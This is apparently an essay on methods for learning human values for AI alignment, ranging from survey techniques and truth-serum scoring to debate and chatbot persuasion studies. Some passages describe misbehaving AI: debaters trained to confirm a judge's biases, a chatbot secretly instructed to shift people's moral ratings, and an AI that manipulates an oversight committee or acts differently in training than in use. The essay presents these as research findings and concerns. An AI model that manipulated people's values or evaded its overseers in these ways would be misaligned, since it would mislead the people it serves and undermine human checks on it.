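### A test against a real vote

In November 2011 Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, 44% of likely voters said they planned to oppose it, but 57.6% of voters did. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used the official result to test several ways of asking people how they had voted (*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, 2015). They telephoned people listed in public records as having voted, in 19 counties where 65.3% of voters had opposed the amendment.

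When the interviewers asked directly, 45% said they had voted "yes" and only 30% said "no". Another 19% gave no answer, and 5% said they had not voted on the measure. The missing answers therefore explain some of the shortfall in reported "no" votes, but even among people who named a side, only 40% said they had voted "no".

For randomised response, people tossed a coin in private. They were to say "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment, and otherwise "no". Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Heads should account for 50 percentage points. The other 18.5 must come from people who got tails and had voted for the amendment, which is 37% of those who got tails. So an estimated 63% voted against it, very close to the official figure.

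Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran a list experiment and an *endorsement experiment*. In the endorsement experiment, everyone rated the state's governor, but interviewers told half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. If that half rated him lower, the researchers inferred opposition to the amendment. The table compares the methods, with answers weighted to make the respondents more like the voters in each county.

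| Method | Average error in the "no" share (points) | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24 | 19% |
| List experiment | −15 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +7 | Under 1% |
| Randomised response | +4 | 13% |

The researchers chose counties where they expected a lot of concealment, so direct questions would usually be more accurate than they were here. Only about 5% of the people they tried to reach took part. If supporters of the amendment were more willing to respond, some of the direct question's error came from who answered rather than from misreporting, and randomised response came so close partly by luck. Still, people responded to the survey as a whole in much the same way under each method, so differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between the direct question and randomised response.

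However, the coin may have worked for a different reason from the one Warner gave. People were hiding opposition to the amendment, but nobody who had voted for it was supposed to say "no", so anyone who said "no" revealed what they might have wanted to hide. Perhaps the procedure felt private even though it wasn't.

Or perhaps some of the "no" answers were mistakes. In a practice round, people had to say "yes" if they got heads or had voted in the election at all. They had all voted, so they should all have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". If the same proportion had said "no" to the main question regardless of their vote, the corrected estimate would be about 50% instead of 63%. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no sign that counties with more of these mistakes had higher estimates, which is some evidence against this explanation.

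A coin also fixes the rate of false answers only if people toss it and follow the instructions, and some people may not have tossed it properly. Among those willing to say how their practice toss landed, 65% said heads. The researchers recalculated the result on the assumption that some people had skipped the toss and simply claimed heads, and got 54.9%. But if 65% of people had given the automatic "yes" to the main question, the same answers would imply that 90% of them had opposed the amendment.

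Even an estimate of 50% or 55% would be closer to the truth than the 40% from the direct question. But the researchers could judge this only because they had a vote count, and no such count exists for values. The method is also uncommon. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (2015) found surprisingly few applications of it in the half-century after Warner's article.

### Paying people to be honest

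Drazen Prelec proposed another approach in 2004, called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. The researcher then pays them according to a score. For an answer k, the score is

log(share of people who gave answer k / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for k).

An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted, using the geometric mean of their predictions (the nth root of the product of n numbers). A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

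Someone trying to guess which answer will be surprisingly popular has reason to pick their own, because their view is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone in a town knows that either 60% or 20% of residents care about hens, and thinks the two equally likely. A woman who cares is more likely to live in a town where caring is common, so she gives the 60% figure a 75% chance of being right and predicts that 50% of residents care. By the same reasoning, a man who doesn't care predicts 33%. She therefore expects other people's predictions to be too low on average and does better to say "yes", while he expects them to be too high and does better to say "no".

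If everyone else answers and predicts honestly, the scores come out as follows.

| Answer | Score if 60% care | Score if 20% care | Expected by someone who cares | Expected by someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Each respondent expects to earn more by telling the truth. In game theory, this makes honesty an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own answer. Prelec's proof requires a large number of respondents who start with the same beliefs about the population, update them by Bayes' rule, and expect everyone else to be honest.

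Lying can also be an equilibrium. If everyone said "yes" to mean "no" and predicted the others' answers accordingly, the scores would be the same with the labels reversed, and nobody would gain by being the only honest person. This is unlikely, but it shows that the scores alone can't establish which answer means what. More realistically, someone may expect most people to exaggerate how much they care about hens, and the proof doesn't show that honesty will pay for that person. The payment also has to outweigh the reason for lying, and a few cents won't be enough for a woman who thinks her neighbours will see her answer.

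*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking people which items, such as brand names and scientific terms, they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could tell when people exaggerated. People paid according to the scoring rule claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when the researchers also gave them a reason to exaggerate. *Validating Bayesian truth serum* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method also made answers more honest in large online surveys where the researchers knew what honest answers should look like on average.

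These results show that payment can discourage people from claiming things they know to be false or haven't checked. How much that helps with questions about values is less clear, because recognising a brand is simple and few people have much to lose by admitting they don't recognise one.

### Working out who is reliable

A researcher who can't reward honesty may be able to estimate each person's accuracy by comparing different people's answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for medical records, where several observers may report different things about the same patient and nobody knows the right answer. The method starts with an initial estimate of the truth, such as the majority's answer, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. It then revises the estimate of the truth, giving more weight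 to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge which of several hundred acquaintances care about animals. Ana agrees with Ben on 74% of them and with Carla on 66%, while Ben and Carla agree on 62%. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, this happens with probability

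pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The three agreement rates fit accuracies of 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla. So we can learn how often each of them is wrong without finding out who really cares about animals.

But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the three rates equally well. On this reading, the friends are usually wrong, and most of the people they describe as caring about animals don't care. The same happens with any set of answers. If we reverse every hidden truth and replace each accuracy p with 1 − p, an observer who was right 90% of the time about one set of truths becomes someone who is right 10% of the time about the opposite set, and the answers are exactly as likely as before. (The egg buyer who always acts against his own wants is the same trick applied to behaviour.)

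Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the usual assumptions that rule out the reversed reading. A researcher can assume that everyone is right at least half the time, that people are right at least half the time on average, or that one particular person is right at least half the time. Any of these is easy to believe about doctors reading a patient's chart. They are harder to believe about a question that most people answer to please the interviewer, and the answers themselves can't confirm them.

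The method also needs people's errors to be unrelated once the truth is given, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, describes as the key assumption. This assumption fails when everyone feels the same pressure. Suppose 30% of the acquaintances pretend to love animals so convincingly that all three friends believe them, and each friend independently judges 90% of the others correctly. Each friend is then right only 63% of the time. But because the friends agree on every fake, any two of them agree about 87% of the time overall. Their shared mistake therefore raises the formula's estimate of their accuracy to 93%.

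The method also doesn't suit questions on which people have different values. It assumes that each question has one true answer. That makes sense when the question is whether the egg buyer cares about hens, but not when it is which of two replies about abortion is better. An annotator with unusual moral views would disagree with the others, so the method would rate them as inaccurate and give their answers less weight.

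A developer who instead tries to model several types of annotator will not get enough information from comparisons between two responses at a time, according to a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. If each person makes only one comparison, every pair of responses splits the group evenly. The same would happen in a second group where half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would need to know which group it was, and could find out by asking people to rank all three responses.

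### A statement as a choice

All of these calculations use a model of how likely a person is to give each answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general model that covers comparisons, instructions, demonstrations and even switching a robot off. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody mentioned. A *grounding function*, ψ, links each option to what the machine would do in response. The chance that the person picks option c is then

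P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the person's reward function, β is how reliably they choose the better option, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. If an option could lead to several outcomes, r is their average reward. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but now applied to words. The machine starts with some probability for each possible reward function, and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each choice.

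We can learn more from a statement by considering what the person could have said instead than by reading it literally. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moved would obey, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

The egg buyer might tell a shopping assistant "not caged" in a shop that sells caged, barn and free-range eggs. Suppose he could have said "free-range" or "any eggs" instead, and that the assistant picks at random from the boxes that fit his words. If he likes barn and free-range equally (both worth 1 to him, and caged 0), then with β = 4 he says "not caged" 44% of the time. If he values only free-range, he says it 11% of the time, because it might get him barn eggs. An assistant that thought these two preferences equally likely beforehand should now be 80% sure that he likes barn eggs as much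 as free-range.

The model can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the reward function. For example, a person's instruction, the box he put back on the shelf and the complaint he made last week could all contribute to one estimate of his reward function.

But the formula scores a statement only by what it gets the machine to do. If the buyer asks for free-range eggs partly to impress a guest who is listening, the assistant would infer that he values the eggs. A developer could add the guest's opinion to the reward, but would have to know that the guest was there and how much the buyer wanted to impress them. Lowering β would only allow for more random mistakes.

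### When the model of the speaker is wrong

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person could learn a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied this with simulated people. When a system had the correct model of a person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes made it easier to infer what the person wanted. When the system instead modelled everyone as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences became less accurate, and this loss was far larger than the differences in accuracy between kinds of irrationality that were modelled correctly.

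In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a much larger one further away. A system that assumes they considered both rewards infers that they value the small one nearly as much as the large one. Someone who gives a false answer out of short-sightedness, without meaning to mislead, could cause the same kind of error.

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong values or completely wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen. In their pessimistic result, a person departs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. But this result requires departures tailored to the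 exact actions the system observes, and there is little reason to expect real people to depart from the model in that way.

Their optimistic result says that the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2 / c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed model is from the person's real behaviour (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c is larger when the person's choices point more sharply to one reward function. Halving D halves the limit on the error. If people's answers hardly depend on their values, c is small and the guarantee is weak. The survey formula shows why. Suppose 55% of people say "yes", t is 60%, and the researcher believes that f is 50%. The estimate is that half hold the value. If f is really 54%, only 17% do.

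The result requires that once someone prefers an option, valuing it more never makes them less likely to choose it. This is plausible for ice cream, but it could fail for speech. A man with a mild prejudice might admit it, while a man with a strong one, who knows how it would sound, might deny having any. His denial would then look like the answer of someone with no prejudice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who relied on the guarantee when its conditions didn't hold could get a very bad outcome without knowing it.

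They also tested the idea with ten people playing a computer game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to underestimate gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The system had to work out from their play where the pad was. The system's error shrank steadily, with no sudden failures, as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with a model of how these people really played.

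This is encouraging, but the system had to learn only one number, which the researchers could check. They also assumed that a single reward function fits the person best, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. So the result supports working on better models of people once we have agreed what would count as a mistake.

Weaker assumptions about a person are less likely to be false, but they also support fewer conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If a system assumes only that their average shortfall from the best choice eventually disappears, it can learn which option they like best in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the rest. To estimate the whole reward function, it needs an assumption about how they choose among inferior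 options, such as Boltzmann rationality. People who misjudge their options violate that assumption too, because a Boltzmann-rational person knows exactly how much each option is worth to them.

### People who do not know the answer

These methods deal with different faults. A spinner protects people who fear disapproval, but someone who wants to influence the result can say "yes" whatever the spinner shows. Payment may outweigh a small wish to impress or influence others, and it gives careless people a reason to concentrate. Comparing informants can expose a person who is careless or has a private grudge, since their errors will not match anyone else's. A developer with a good model of the speaker can correct even a bias that everyone shares, but somebody has to describe the bias first.

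All of these methods need a respondent who knows the answer. If the egg buyer has deceived himself about how much he cares about the hens, the spinner keeps his mistaken answer private and the Bayesian truth serum pays him for it. His sister's answers might reveal his mistake, but only if she knows better than he does. The model by Jeon and colleagues assumes that, apart from random slips, he chooses his words according to what he really values, so it can't represent a man who is consistently wrong about his own values.

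People who have no view are a different problem, because Warner's formula divides the population into those who care about hens and those who don't. It will produce an estimate even if most respondents had never thought about hens until they read the spinner. If the researcher changed "I care about hens" to "I care about the suffering of hens", the estimate could rise from 30% to 45% even if everyone followed the spinner and told the truth both times.

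## Whether reflection or a theory of values can correct the answers

Someone who has never thought about hens, or has deceived himself about them, might give a better answer after thinking it over. One proposal is therefore to count only the answers people give under good conditions, or would give under ideal ones. Armstrong doubted that this would be enough, arguing that developers need a theory of human values before they can tell which conditions are good.

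### Answers with the limitations removed

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell define alignment by the answers a person would give in reflective equilibrium, without their limitations. The philosopher John Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

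Suppose the egg buyer believes that needless cruelty is wrong and that buying cheap eggs is fine. When he learns how caged hens live, he could give up the cheap eggs, or he could decide that a hen's suffering matters less than he had thought. Both positions are consistent. If his choice depends on whether he talks to a vet or a farmer first, the definition gives him two sets of values.

Irving and Askell admit that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They cite Robert Sugden, an economist who rejects the picture of a perfectly rational being inside each of us, trapped in an error-prone shell. Without such a being, removing someone's errors need not reveal an answer they already had. Anyone who defines values by reflective equilibrium must then assume either that the path of a person's reflection hardly affects where it ends, or that any end point they might reach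 is acceptable.

Since nobody has unlimited time, Irving and Askell suggest approximating the ideal by changing the question. A developer would ask "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" rather than just "Do you prefer A or B?" The supermarket might ask the egg buyer whether it should drop caged eggs, given that this would add a euro to the price of a box. But whoever chooses the argument can steer the answer, and a campaigner would tell him about the hens' living conditions instead of the price.

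### Debate as a way of asking

Debate is meant to solve this problem by having two opponents choose the arguments. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person reads the transcript and decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems only to win, in the hope that honesty will be the winning strategy because each system can expose the other's false or misleading claims.

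In Irving and Askell's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. If the first system is good at predicting which arguments would work, its silence suggests that no other objection would have succeeded, so the judge doesn't have to hear every possible objection.

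The example assumes that the assistant already knows what the traveller values. In another version of the debate, one side says that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The traveller is the judge, and he can check this claim about his own preferences only by asking himself. Those preferences are what a value learner is trying to find out.

Irving and Askell warn that debate could also make a judge's biases worse. Debate may help a judge reach a fairer verdict than he would alone if he is willing to give up a bias once someone points it out. But a judge who enjoys hearing his bias confirmed will reward whichever system confirms it, and training will then make systems very good at doing so. The egg buyer who wants to seem kind, for example, might favour the debater who told him that a decent man like him could never accept cages. Irving and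 Askell guess that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. They don't know whether most people are above it.

They proposed finding out by using people as the debaters, with one of them lying. In an informal trial on a question in computer science, even the layperson who was present for the debate believed the liar. That person had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater hadn't noticed. (In a second trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.)

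Such experiments need questions with known answers, so their results apply to values only if skill at judging facts carries over to judging values. A partial solution is to test whether debate reduces a recognised bias. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs to employers and found that otherwise identical applications got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so it would be an improvement if a few rounds of debate reduced its effect. This test can't be used where people disagree about whether something is a bias.

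### Whether giving reasons improves answers

A debate makes its judge pay attention to reasons. Psychologists have found that this can change people's preferences, and not always for the better.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams that trained experts had also rated. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the students who had not analysed their reasons, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, as did those who evaluated every attribute of every course.

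Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people give the reasons easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. Someone may enjoy a jam without knowing why, notice that it is lumpy, and conclude that they don't like it much.

The MIT Press Reader suggests some caution because most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have relied on poor memories of the taste. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to show much. Taste may also be unusually hard to describe.

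A more basic problem is that a student who disagrees with an expert about jam has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, conceded this and judged choices by a better standard, whether people were still happy with them weeks later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then chose one to take home, with nobody watching. Of those who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

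When they chose their posters, the women who had given reasons liked them as much as the other women liked theirs. When a researcher telephoned about three and a half weeks later, they were less satisfied than the others. Wilson and colleagues think their original tastes returned after the reasons had faded. However, even among women who chose a painting, those who had given reasons were less satisfied. A bad choice may therefore not be the whole explanation, and the groups are too small to tell what else contributed.

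This is evidence against treating the more reasoned answer as the truer one, but weaker evidence against reflection in general, because people can reflect in other ways. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study by Hauser and colleagues in which people decided whether they would consider buying each of 30 realistic products and stated the rules they were using. A week later they judged 30 more. People were better at predicting their own later decisions if they had practised on realistic choices, or worked through a highly structured exercise, before stating their rules. Perhaps people learn more about their preferences by making choices than by explaining them. Knowledge of the subject may also matter. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people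 who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot.

Thinking about reasons also affects moral judgements. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, gave people 12 moral dilemmas in four versions each. A moral norm forbade the proposed action in two versions and required it in the other two. Within each pair, acting would do more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. By comparing answers across the versions, the researchers could estimate how much people responded to norms, how much they responded to consequences, and how much they simply preferred to do nothing.

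In three experiments, people who thought about reasons responded more strongly to moral norms than people who went with their gut. The effect did not depend on how long they took. In the third experiment, people who thought about reasons also responded more strongly to norms than people who thought about their intuitions. Thinking about reasons had no reliable effect on how much people responded to consequences.

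Whether these answers are better depends on one's moral theory. A Kantian would probably approve of the change, and a utilitarian would see no gain. People may also have changed their answers because they expected to defend them. In the first experiment, with 165 people, the researchers told the group thinking about reasons that they would have to justify some of their answers at the end. "It is wrong to kill" is easier to defend to a stranger than a calculation about how many people would die. If that is why their answers changed, asking them to think about reasons partly restored the wish for approval that anonymous surveys try to remove. As in the kidney studies, the experiment shows that people's answers changed but not which answer to follow.

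### When an AI leads the conversation

An AI system could take people through this kind of reflection far more cheaply than a human interviewer could, but it might also change their answers.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay where their partner is happy. After writing advice on each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their values in general. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

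After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as caring for others and respecting tradition. Compared with the group who only read, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation. Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while unadjusted ratings for concern for others hardly fell. By the third questionnaire, after a dilemma without AI, the difference from the reading group had almost disappeared.

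The extra thought may have caused this, rather than what the models wrote, because the conversations took a few minutes longer than reading and required people to think actively. But if people had discovered something about their values, the discovery should have lasted until the next questionnaire. A developer who recorded their values straight after the conversation would have recorded a passing state. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before such a conversation, or again some time after it.

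All three models moved people in the same direction, so asking more people would not have averaged the change away. Each model also gave very similar replies to participants who had written quite different things. This could be a problem for debate too, because two debaters built from the same model might disagree about the answer and still leave out the same considerations.

Changes that last are not necessarily improvements either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if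 it was below. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for acts that people had not discussed in moral terms.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so some of the movement could be extreme ratings drifting back by chance, though Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. If asked two weeks later, many would presumably have given the new ratings as their own considered views.

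Other experiments have found similar effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to an AI programmed to follow moral rules became about three-quarters of a standard deviation more inclined to follow them than a control group. People who talked to one programmed to seek the best overall outcome moved towards that view by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots which framed the issue in terms of particular values changed how people would set the US defence budget. Some people whose values clashed with the framing held on to their original preference more firmly.

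In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that asking people for their preferences always helps to form those preferences. They want developers to control this influence so that people's values change in ways they would endorse on reflection, and not through manipulation. The aim seems sensible, but we usually find out whether someone endorses a change by asking them after it has happened.

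Another approach is to have other people judge whether a change in values was an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected values from participants and used a language model to write stories about a fictional person moving from one value to another. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if it clarifies what was really important in the other, or balances it with something else that matters. Where a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link between the two values, and these links form what they call a moral graph. About 70% of participants said they learned something about other people's values.

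The method can rank a considered value above a crude one without relying on the person who holds it. But the judgements of wisdom are also answers from people, and each story includes the reasoning for the change, with nobody arguing against it. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a related difficulty. An AI system inferred people's values from their conversations with a chatbot, and its assessment sometimes differed from what they had reported. The researchers asked participants whether this revealed their own blind spot or a limitation of the AI, a question that a person with a blind spot is badly placed to answer.

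### Why Armstrong wanted a theory

Armstrong thought no collection of practical methods would be enough. He distinguished four ways of working out what people value: assuming their choices roughly serve their aims, listening to what they say, watching for emotions such as regret and joy, and following an explicit procedure, such as asking what idealised people would conclude. These methods mostly agree in everyday life. For example, someone who regrets a purchase will usually say so and avoid making it again.

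He compared this to a town with only two kinds of weather, sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature are different measurements, but you can use any one of them to determine whether it is snowing. If the town starts to have rain or cloudy days, they stop agreeing. A powerful AI system could likewise put people in situations unlike any they have known, where their choices, words and regrets imply different values. Armstrong noted that we would even want it to, since a world without absolute poverty would be such a situation. It would then be useless to ask whether to follow people's words or their regrets, because the reason for trusting either was that they used to agree.

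The methods already fail in ordinary situations. In 1919 some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have misread their play. People don't expect candid statements of values in a courtroom or a political debate. People also pay to see frightening films, so their fear doesn't show that they want to avoid those films.

We usually recognise these exceptions and broadly agree about them. For example, most people know that others are more honest in a relaxed private conversation than in a stressful public one. But we can't write down the rule we are using, and a developer would need a written rule to program this judgment. People also disagree about some exceptions. Armstrong mentions economists who deny that mental illness exists, whereas psychiatrists and most other people are sure that it does.

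Developers could use human judgement to fix each failure as it appears. But people's judgements about whether a method has failed are also inconsistent and easily swayed, so the fixes would need correcting too. Developers might then look for the people with the best judgement, work out the conditions in which they are least biased, and automate their verdicts. Armstrong called this silly. He thought developers should first work out what human values are, so that they could say when a method had gone wrong and why.

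His own theory was to have three parts: a way to identify a person's basic preferences, including preferences about their preferences; a way to combine them into something like a single reward function; and some guarantee that small errors or different choices in the first two parts would not lead to disaster.

Such a theory would be a worked-out set of normative assumptions, and people would still have to decide whether to accept it. Armstrong has to assume that they can recognise a good theory more reliably than they can judge individual cases. That is somewhat plausible, because critics can examine a stated principle and test it on many cases, which they can't do with a hunch. But if the theory implied that the egg buyer should pay triple for his eggs, we would have to decide whether to correct him or the theory, probably using the same intuitions as before.

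One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that people's values refer to the world as they imagine it, which may not match the world as an AI system understands it. The egg buyer may picture "free-range" hens on a green hillside, when the legal standard allows much less attractive conditions. A theory would have to determine whether he values the hillside, the label or the hens' comfort.

### Leaving the theory to wiser people

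The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a proposal, called indirect normativity, that roughly defines our values as whatever a group of simulated people would conclude after working on the question in an ideal environment. Wei Dai, who has written a lot about AI safety, asked why these idealised people couldn't find the theory themselves. If their conclusion had nothing to do with what we really value, he asked, how could we hope to do better?

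Armstrong replied that we can already see how such a group might go wrong. Its members might pressure one another, or become very strange in ways we can't predict. Since we can describe these failures from outside, the group's conclusion can't be what we *mean* by human values. Another reader pointed out that the group could also isolate some of its members, examine them from outside, and correct any failure we can foresee.

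Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, since we could leave every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems himself, and he didn't trust the group to notice them before its members had changed too much. He also thought we understand the pressures on us today better than those on simulated people in the future, and have more reason to trust our present values than theirs. He therefore wanted to settle the questions about values early and leave the technical ones for later. Dai's approach assumes that the group will still care about what we care about when it finishes, and we would need some idea of what we care about now to check that.

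The two positions are closer than this suggests. Someone else argued that people might only need to work out a core set of considerations in advance, and that the group could find the rest from those. Armstrong agreed, adding that a theory of values would supply some of that core directly.

Another commenter proposed combining evidence from people's choices, words and emotions, which should be more robust than any one of them because each fails in different ways. He compared this to forecasting, where he would usually bet on the average of 50 untrained people over a single expert. Armstrong agreed that combining methods was a good idea, but asked what counts as a failure, since without a theory we have only vague intuitions about which method has gone wrong.

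Averaging forecasts works without a theory because the forecasters are all estimating the same thing and their errors partly cancel. Applying this to values requires assuming that choices, words and regrets all measure one thing, and that their errors will keep cancelling in unfamiliar situations. The first assumption is the one in dispute. Still, disagreement between methods is useful even if nobody can say which is wrong, because a system can treat it as a signal to stop and ask for help.

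### People as the source of information

Sophie Bridgers and her colleagues defended a different position in an online exchange about how people and AI can oversee AI systems together. They had written that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. A critic objected that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them, and might even say that an AI had judged a case better than they had.

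Bridgers replied that they had meant that something is a human value only if people hold it, so an AI's action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They had not meant that people always report their values correctly. People can get them wrong because of time pressure, poor incentives or a lack of expertise. She thought it would have been clearer to call people the *source of information* about human values.

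She also described how developers might use that source. Carefully chosen and trained people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI system would turn their answers into a draft constitution, with examples of how it would apply. The people would then criticise the draft, and their criticisms might reveal exceptions they had forgotten to mention. The AI could object when a criticism contradicted something they had written earlier.

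The critic agreed that people are the source, but disagreed that developers should mainly try to make them more accurate. He doubted that people are consistent even in neutral conditions. Some may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of who they are rather than as errors. Considered opinions can depend on what a person happened to read, so "accuracy" may not have a single meaning. He wanted AI systems to learn a notion of values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement.

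Bridgers has to assume that we can identify the best conditions for answering before we know the right answers. Her critic has to assume that we can say which differences shouldn't count under a robust notion. The egg buyer's hunger when he answered presumably shouldn't count, but it is less clear whether his visit to a farm should.

They also disagreed about whether people would need to stay involved. The critic argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict and act on the prediction. Real meetings might even be more dangerous, since the AI could manipulate the people in the room. Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate, or that the AI had learned the right notion of values. She added that people's values change, and that a system might behave well in training but differently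 in use. Some people would therefore have to keep checking it, and developers would have to decide how far to trust the checkers' answers.
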